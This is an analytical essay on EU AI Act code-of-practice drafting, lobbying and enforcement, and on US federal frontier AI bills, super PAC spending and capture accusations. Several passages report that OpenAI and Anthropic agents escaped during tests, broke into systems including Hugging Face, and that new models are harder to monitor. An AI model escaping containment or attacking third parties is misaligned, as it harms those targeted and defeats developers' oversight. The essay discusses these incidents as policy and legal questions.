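The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, describes how this worked. Reportedly, a little over 30 companies were invited to the separate workshops, 15 of them American. About 350 other organisations, including publishers, universities and rights groups, could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an app, where other participants could vote for the questions, and officials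 normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, but they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations, but headcount matters much less when developers can talk to the drafters and most other participants can't.

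The Commission had some justification for the workshops. Under the AI Act, all developers of these models may be invited to help draw up the code, while others may only support the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission had included civil society without having to. The drafters also needed facts that only developers had, such as how long a serious safety test takes. None of this explains the missing minutes, since trade secrets could have been left out of them.

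The Commission also hired consultants to help run the process. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman that these ties were a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions, though sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted thought the ties could be a problem but didn't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

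According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

### What changed between drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The final code, from July 2025, names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It no longer has separate entries for large-scale discrimination or the use of models to automate AI research, which METR has since studied at Anthropic.

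| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional in most cases | Not one of the four named risks, but companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |
| Training data from third parties | Check it for copyright problems | Make reasonable efforts to get information about it | No specific duty |
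| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit uses that infringe | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Use proportionate technical safeguards and prohibit such uses |

Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence that the code was diluted concerns discrimination. In confidential papers to governments, Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical words, for this risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. That draft also softened the copyright measures that both companies had objected to.

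The companies argued that the code went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. This legal objection deserves an answer, because a code shouldn't add duties that legislators never adopted. The Act also defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, which may exclude discrimination, since much smaller models can discriminate too. The Commission presented the third draft as more streamlined, with refined commitments. That could describe either good editing or a retreat, and the drafters may have had their own reasons for the changes.

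The campaigners published their investigation before the final code came out, and the code doesn't entirely fit their account. It reversed some of the third draft's concessions on fundamental rights and infringing output, but dropped the measure on third-party data altogether.

Companies more clearly failed to get what they wanted on outside evaluation. One of the campaigners' sources, who worked on AI governance at a nonprofit, said that companies had resisted it, though much less than they resisted the copyright measures. The final code still requires independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searches properly and can't find anyone qualified. Few organisations can do the work, so companies may use the second exception often.

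### Who signed and who refused

Most leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought against binding rules two years earlier. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It had made the same objections to the second draft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

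Meta still has to comply with the Act, but by not signing the code it gave up a convenient way to prove that it does. It might also get more questions from the Commission, which told signatories that it would mainly check whether they were following the code.

### Late standards and the digital omnibus

The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but the standards were far from ready. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, so companies faced legal duties without an agreed way of meeting them.

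In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The US government had already written to the Commission opposing the code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, opposed delaying the Act and stressed that the standards had to be ready (MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*).

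In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several technology laws. Under the proposal, the main high-risk rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The version lawmakers adopted in 2026 dropped the link to standards and set 2 December 2027 as the start date. For high-risk systems built into products such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

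Late standards explain roughly 11 months of the 16-month delay. The standards bodies were aiming at the time to finish by the end of 2026, and under the proposal the rules would then have applied from about the end of June 2027. The other five months may reflect industry pressure, or the fact that a fixed date is easier to plan for and leaves room for further slippage. The effects of late standards and industry pressure are also hard to separate, because companies employ many of the people who write the standards, though there is no good evidence that they slowed the work on purpose.

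Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the whole omnibus largely on lobbying by big technology companies. That seems to overstate lobbying's role in the delay to the high-risk rules. The missing standards were a real problem, because a law doesn't protect many people if nobody knows how to follow it.

The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, after ten of the twelve months had passed.

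### Powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require access to them. It can also interview a company's staff, and it runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers (McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The largest fine for a developer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that comes to

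0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also take a model off the European market.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that uses these powers, has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan put the unit's staff at 36, and the Commission announced 38 more people when enforcement began. By either count, the safety unit is about the size of METR, but it has a legal right to see things that METR has to ask for.

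Critics inside and outside the EU's institutions think this is too little. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers within weeks. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the questions went to dozens of companies. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

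The AI Office paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic because of the summer's break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

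These are good questions, and some go beyond what OpenAI had let METR examine. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

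### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act may not apply to the break-ins. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews).

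An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office won't police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The argument has a gap. To fine OpenAI, the Commission would have to show that the company broke a duty, presumably the duty to assess and reduce risks. That failure would have happened before the escape, during the testing phase, which the official said the Act doesn't cover.

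The Commission has better arguments available:

- The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI never meant to run one, however, and the Act seems to have planned trials in mind.
- A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. So at least one duty starts before release.
- Some of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, testing it again was not testing before release.

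A fourth argument concerns models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published before the break-ins, reads the Act's research exemptions narrowly. One covers models built and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks this would include something like a model made for interpretability experiments, but not one that helps the company develop products. The other covers testing and ends when a company puts a system into service, which Apollo Research thinks includes use by the company's own staff. If OpenAI's researchers were already using the internal model for everyday work, the testing exemption might have ended before July. Apollo Research calls the question open.

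The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them over the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack ended about three weeks before the Commission's powers began. The duties, however, had been in force for almost a year by then.

Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better for a model that no one has yet used outside tests. It would also leave the EU unable to act against some of the most dangerous work developers do. If the courts agree with him, lawmakers will have to amend the Act to cover that work, because a code of practice can't extend the law.

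### Expertise or control?

Joint drafting gave the Commission knowledge it lacked. The code's safety chapter is based on the developers' own safety policies, which is another case of agenda-setting. But the chapter also includes measures that not every developer took before, such as outside evaluation and a detailed report to the AI Office on each model.

Without minutes, outsiders can't tell how much of this came from the private workshops, but the changes required different kinds of knowledge. Developers may well know better than officials whether enough qualified evaluators exist, so an exception for developers who fail to find one could be a reasonable use of their expertise. But Google and Microsoft have no special knowledge of whether discrimination on a huge scale should count as a systemic risk, because that depends on what the law ought to protect.

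The change on discrimination also comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers of these models, which puts a public interest on record. The third draft moved away from that interest after two companies had asked for the change. The test also requires evidence that the drafters made the change because of the request, and that evidence is missing. The final code restored part of the protection, so any capture was weak.

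The companies' main advantage was probably that the Commission needed their signatures and had to offer enough to get them. One civil society representative told the campaigners that a code without the companies would be a joke. The Act allowed the Commission to write the rules itself if the code wasn't ready by August 2025, but to threaten that convincingly, it would have needed enough technical staff to write them well.

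It needs those staff even more now that it has to enforce the code. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories, including Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, starting with how much compute a company used and how its models scored in tests.

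## The contest over federal AI law in the United States

The European Union has a law for frontier models but few people to enforce it. The United States has no such federal law, and since 2025 politicians and companies have fought over whether to write one and whether states may keep their own. Each side accuses the other of regulatory capture. Opponents of regulation say companies such as Anthropic ask for strict rules to shut out rivals. Supporters say Meta, and investors in companies such as OpenAI, spend heavily on elections to avoid any rules.

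### From a moratorium to three bills

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York and Illinois still went on to adopt frontier AI laws.

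In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to offer voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The administration also used much stronger methods that month. Anthropic had to withdraw its latest models temporarily after the Commerce Department applied export controls to them, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The paper cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

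Days after the order on voluntary reviews, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The bill met resistance from both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose the ban (Roll Call). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

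In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covered only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but that was enough to displace the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A Senate draft in September also proposed overriding state laws, in exchange for a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

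Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed his call. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

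A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival, which is one reason to want a law. According to a policy framework analysed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), this pressure on both companies and countries will increase as AI speeds up its own development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a more modest bill on the same problem, which would have a federal testing centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. It cites a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

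### The three proposals in December

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
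| Licensing | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | No licence and no binding federal safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If a model needs a licence, it stays off the market until an official approves it, so a staff shortage delays releases. If the regulator can only block models, a model goes on sale unless an official objects in time, even if the agency was too busy to review it.

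The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order would have required a written finding and expired after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh one. The developer could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. This would have protected companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also have put the burden of proof on the government in a field where proof is scarce. No federal official could have restricted a model on these grounds in any other way, which might have ruled out improvised measures like those of June.

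The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI for the July break-in, even though nobody at OpenAI meant it to happen. Hashim and colleagues report no comparable rule in the other two bills. The July FRONTIER Act relied on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one duty for 100 days could owe $100 million, far more than under California's SB 53.

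The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let the regulator require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and to maintain human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, eight months after the audits in Illinois start.

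The retreat from preemption is striking because preemption had been the main thing Congress offered companies in return for regulation. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves Utah room for its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). There is still a reasonable case for a national standard. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the July bill, wanted uniform standards instead of fifty different ones (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). But the three main state laws are so similar that complying with all of them costs a company little more than complying with the strictest.

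None of the three is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the original FRONTIER Act as still in committee, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

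### Who paid for the campaigns

Much of the money in this contest went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, was funded largely by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The network favours light federal rules and opposes most state regulation.

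The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Carson runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm in February 2026. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections, and the *New York Times* reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million.

The year's totals come from federal records that The Intercept analysed in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

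| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Public First, all primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of this spent for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, general election, to 26 October | $7.4 million |
| Leading the Future's remaining cash | $34 million |

These figures stop eight days before the election and leave out Meta's committees, so they understate what the industry spent. They also don't show where all the money ended up. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

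The advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such help may feel grateful to the donors, but the voters haven't endorsed the donors' views on AI.

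### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. The two networks spent 42 per cent of their primary money on his candidacy, which Leading the Future opposed and Public First supported. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

One election isn't enough to measure how much the money mattered, even though the result looks like a success for Leading the Future. Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, supported Lasher, who might have won anyway. The published total also combines spending on both sides. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need polls from before and after the advertisements, or a group of similar candidates whom the networks didn't target.

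The campaign also came too late to stop the RAISE Act, which the governor had signed in December. Its more valuable effect would have been to frighten other legislators. Suppose the industry expects new rules to cost it $1 billion, and a campaign against one sponsor makes those rules two percentage points less likely. The campaign is then worth

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

to the industry, whoever wins the seat. But so far there is little sign of such an effect. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and the bills that followed were stronger. Some legislators may have quietly decided not to sponsor anything, which would be hard to detect. Bores himself said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

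*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In November the candidate they had spent most on in the general election lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they had backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly in general, so many of these candidates would probably have lost even without any connection to AI.

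What the spending bought, then, was at most one seat and some fear. It didn't buy preemption.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle suggested in 1983 that regulation often lasts because two very different groups want it. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could give them money.

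Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied this idea to AI in 2023. In his version the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups. His firm later became one of the main funders of Leading the Future.

Yandle's theory allows that the Baptists may be right, since drinking may do great harm whoever profits from a ban on selling alcohol. The theory is more useful for examining the details of a rule, because bootleggers and Baptists want different ones. A bootlegger wants shops to close on Sunday but has no interest in a campaign that persuades people to stop drinking. In an AI bill, the suspicious parts would be those that hurt small rivals without making anybody safer.

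The idea also applies to deregulation. A large company that wants to avoid safety duties can ally with people who sincerely believe that rules will stop start-ups from inventing useful things.

### Do companies want rules to shut out rivals?

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer Cohere, has also accused companies that ask for rules of wanting to shut out rivals. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks capture is the wrong word, because big business created these regulations and has no need to capture them. From the left, Noah (2026) argues in the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

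The accusation has some historical basis. In 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead, it openly advocated licences for powerful models, as CSIS notes.

Whether rules shut out rivals depends mostly on who pays to comply with them. The July FRONTIER Act had three tiers, and each higher tier included all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and incidents |
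| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue, and at least $10 billion spent in three years | A private verifier with continuous access |

A verifier that cost $20 million a year would take 40 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, which could well keep it out of the market, but only 0.4 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $5 billion. The bill would require only the second company to have a verifier. A company at the bottom of the large tier spends an average of $333 million a year on AI development, so even a $3 million audit would add less than 1 per cent to its costs. Because the bill puts the heavier duties on large companies, it is close to the opposite of an entry barrier. If anything, the tiers may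 be too generous, because a laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would have only the lightest duties.

Licensing deserves more suspicion because, while officials examine a new model, an established company can keep selling its old one, but a newcomer with one product earns nothing. Amodei's proposed wait is harder to judge. It would apply to a much stronger model, which the leading company would usually have first, so a rival a few months behind could catch up during the wait. But the leader would keep its lead if every company had to wait whenever it made a large advance.

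The accusation is probably strongest against the proposed antitrust exemption. Companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law, so some supporters of pacing want an exemption. Critics fear that the companies would use it to form a cartel. Customers would bear the cost of a cartel, and excusing small developers from the agreement would help customers only if those developers could compete with the companies in it. An exemption would be safer if it covered only published safety agreements that a public body had approved.

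Rules for frontier AI also have a lot of support from people who wouldn't profit from them. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders in September to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. So even if Anthropic would benefit from a law, its interests don't explain most of the support for one.

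Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

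The draft would put few burdens on anyone, so it would be a strange way for a company to try to exclude its rivals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If Congress had adopted the draft because Anthropic asked for it, corrosive capture would have been the more plausible charge.

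Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June. Amodei's November plan went further, because it would let the government block training as well as release. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. Either way, Sacks's accusation fits the November plan better than it fits the bill Anthropic wrote.

### Do companies buy the absence of rules?

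The second accusation has better evidence of intent. Leading the Future exists to influence AI policy, and it spent millions of dollars opposing a legislator who had sponsored a safety law. Private lobbying rarely becomes public, but Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a September Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

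Opponents of state laws often say that they are protecting small companies. This is a fair point about some laws, such as Colorado's on discrimination by automated systems, which affects many ordinary businesses, but a poor argument against the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Preempting those laws would mostly relieve the largest companies, and would leave the public with less information and perhaps more risk.

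Some people with no stake in AI companies prefer federal rules or fewer rules. Dickinson, for example, argues for relying on general law. But there has been little support for preemption without a strong federal law to replace the state laws, as the 2025 Senate vote and the objections to the June 2026 draft showed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that draft's focus on catastrophic risk but didn't think it justified overriding the states.

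It is much less clear that the money changed policy. The December 2025 order gave the industry something it had wanted, and Sacks helped shape it, but Trump had favoured light regulation of AI since returning to office. The states kept passing laws, and the administration moved towards outside audits. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' intention and action are well documented, but the effect is mostly missing. Congress's failure to pass anything suits these companies, but it is weak evidence of their influence because most bills fail.

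The companies don't fit neatly under one accusation or the other. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call for a slowdown while his company's president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic funds a network whose co-leader campaigned against preemption, yet Anthropic's own draft includes some preemption.

### What the federal testing centre can do

All the proposals depend on the government being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The body with most of the relevant experience is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute.

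CAISI can do real technical work. In late 2024 its predecessor and the British institute tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were about twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because DeepSeek lets people download them.

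CAISI's access to the closed models of American companies depends on agreements with the developers, because no statute lets it demand a model, its training data or a company's internal test results. Congress hasn't established the centre by law, so a future secretary could close it. The June draft would have given CAISI a legal basis but left its technical guidelines voluntary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The government can put strong pressure on a company in other ways, as it did in June, but threatening export controls is a clumsy way to get test results.

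The SAFE AI Act would change this by giving the government evaluators inside the companies and letting CAISI set binding requirements. It would need many more experts to do this well. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. If the government made a similar assessment of eight companies four times a year, it would need

2.5 × 11 × 8 × 4 = 880 weeks of work

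or 20 people who each worked 44 weeks. That would cover only one kind of risk, and it leaves out the testing of each new model before the company uses it. The government would also have to hire these people in competition with the companies they inspect. A law that gave CAISI wide powers and no money might therefore change very little, and the companies could still point to federal oversight as a reason for states to stay out.

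### A new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare the need for one to technical debt, in which programmers take shortcuts to finish on time and later find that every new feature takes more work to add. They argue that Congress has built up a similar "regulatory debt" by relying on old laws for data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. AI companies depend on all of these markets, so a law about a few frontier models would miss many of the problems. The agency would enforce rules on competition and the protection of personal data as well as on safety testing and transparency.

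They are sceptical of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, made in the summer, for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI version would have neither laws to enforce nor an agency above it. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers well even with this support. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, likewise thinks that self-regulation is not enough to make AI laboratories act in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, 2026).

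A new agency could also fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Cultural capture and the revolving door would be particular risks for an agency that dealt only with frontier AI, because it would work with the same few developers. The broader agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would be harder for one industry to dominate, because cloud customers, publishers and small software companies would also press it to act. But it would take longer to set up, and lawsuits over data or competition could draw its attention away from safety. A sensible first step would be a frontier safety office that a larger agency could later absorb.

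*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill created its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. The Commerce Secretary would choose this official, who would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. A company that wanted weak rules would therefore need to influence only one appointment.

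### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on private evaluators called independent verification organisations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the June draft would have had CAISI set up and run the system, and the evaluators would have regularly judged whether a company did enough to reduce its risks. Private organisations can pay higher salaries than the government and start work sooner. The July bill would also have given the evaluators a legal right to see unredacted records at any time, which METR doesn't have at Anthropic.

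The main danger is that the verifier depends on its client for income. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results." This rule is too weak. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. No single payment depends on a favourable result, but a harsh report could cost the verifier $100 million in future business. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business elsewhere.

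The problem is worse when a verifier has few possible clients. Only a handful of companies would fall in the very large tier, so losing one as a client could ruin a small verifier. The simplest solution is for the regulator to collect a fee from every developer and assign the verifiers itself, preferably changing the assignments every few years. The July bill had a weaker safeguard, an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

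Under that bill, verifiers also had to decide whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, a judgement that may not be theirs to make. Technical skill helps to estimate the risk, but how much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper software or new medicines is a political question. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely, and a developer would hire the more optimistic one. An elected legislature, or an agency answerable to it, should set the acceptable level of risk and leave verifiers to check whether a company has met it.

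Some reforms would help even if Congress never settled on a regulator. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. A hospital that becomes more resilient by fixing flaws in its software, for example, is safer from attacks that use any AI model, including foreign models and those below a compute threshold, and it doesn't need to know what a particular model can do.

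Resilience is less exposed to capture by frontier developers, because much of the work falls to hospitals, utilities and public health agencies that those developers don't control. But legislators may be reluctant to spend money preparing for a disaster that hasn't happened. Resilience also works better against attacks that resemble known ones than against a new kind of weapon or a model that its developer can no longer control. For those risks, someone would still need the power to examine the model and stop its release.
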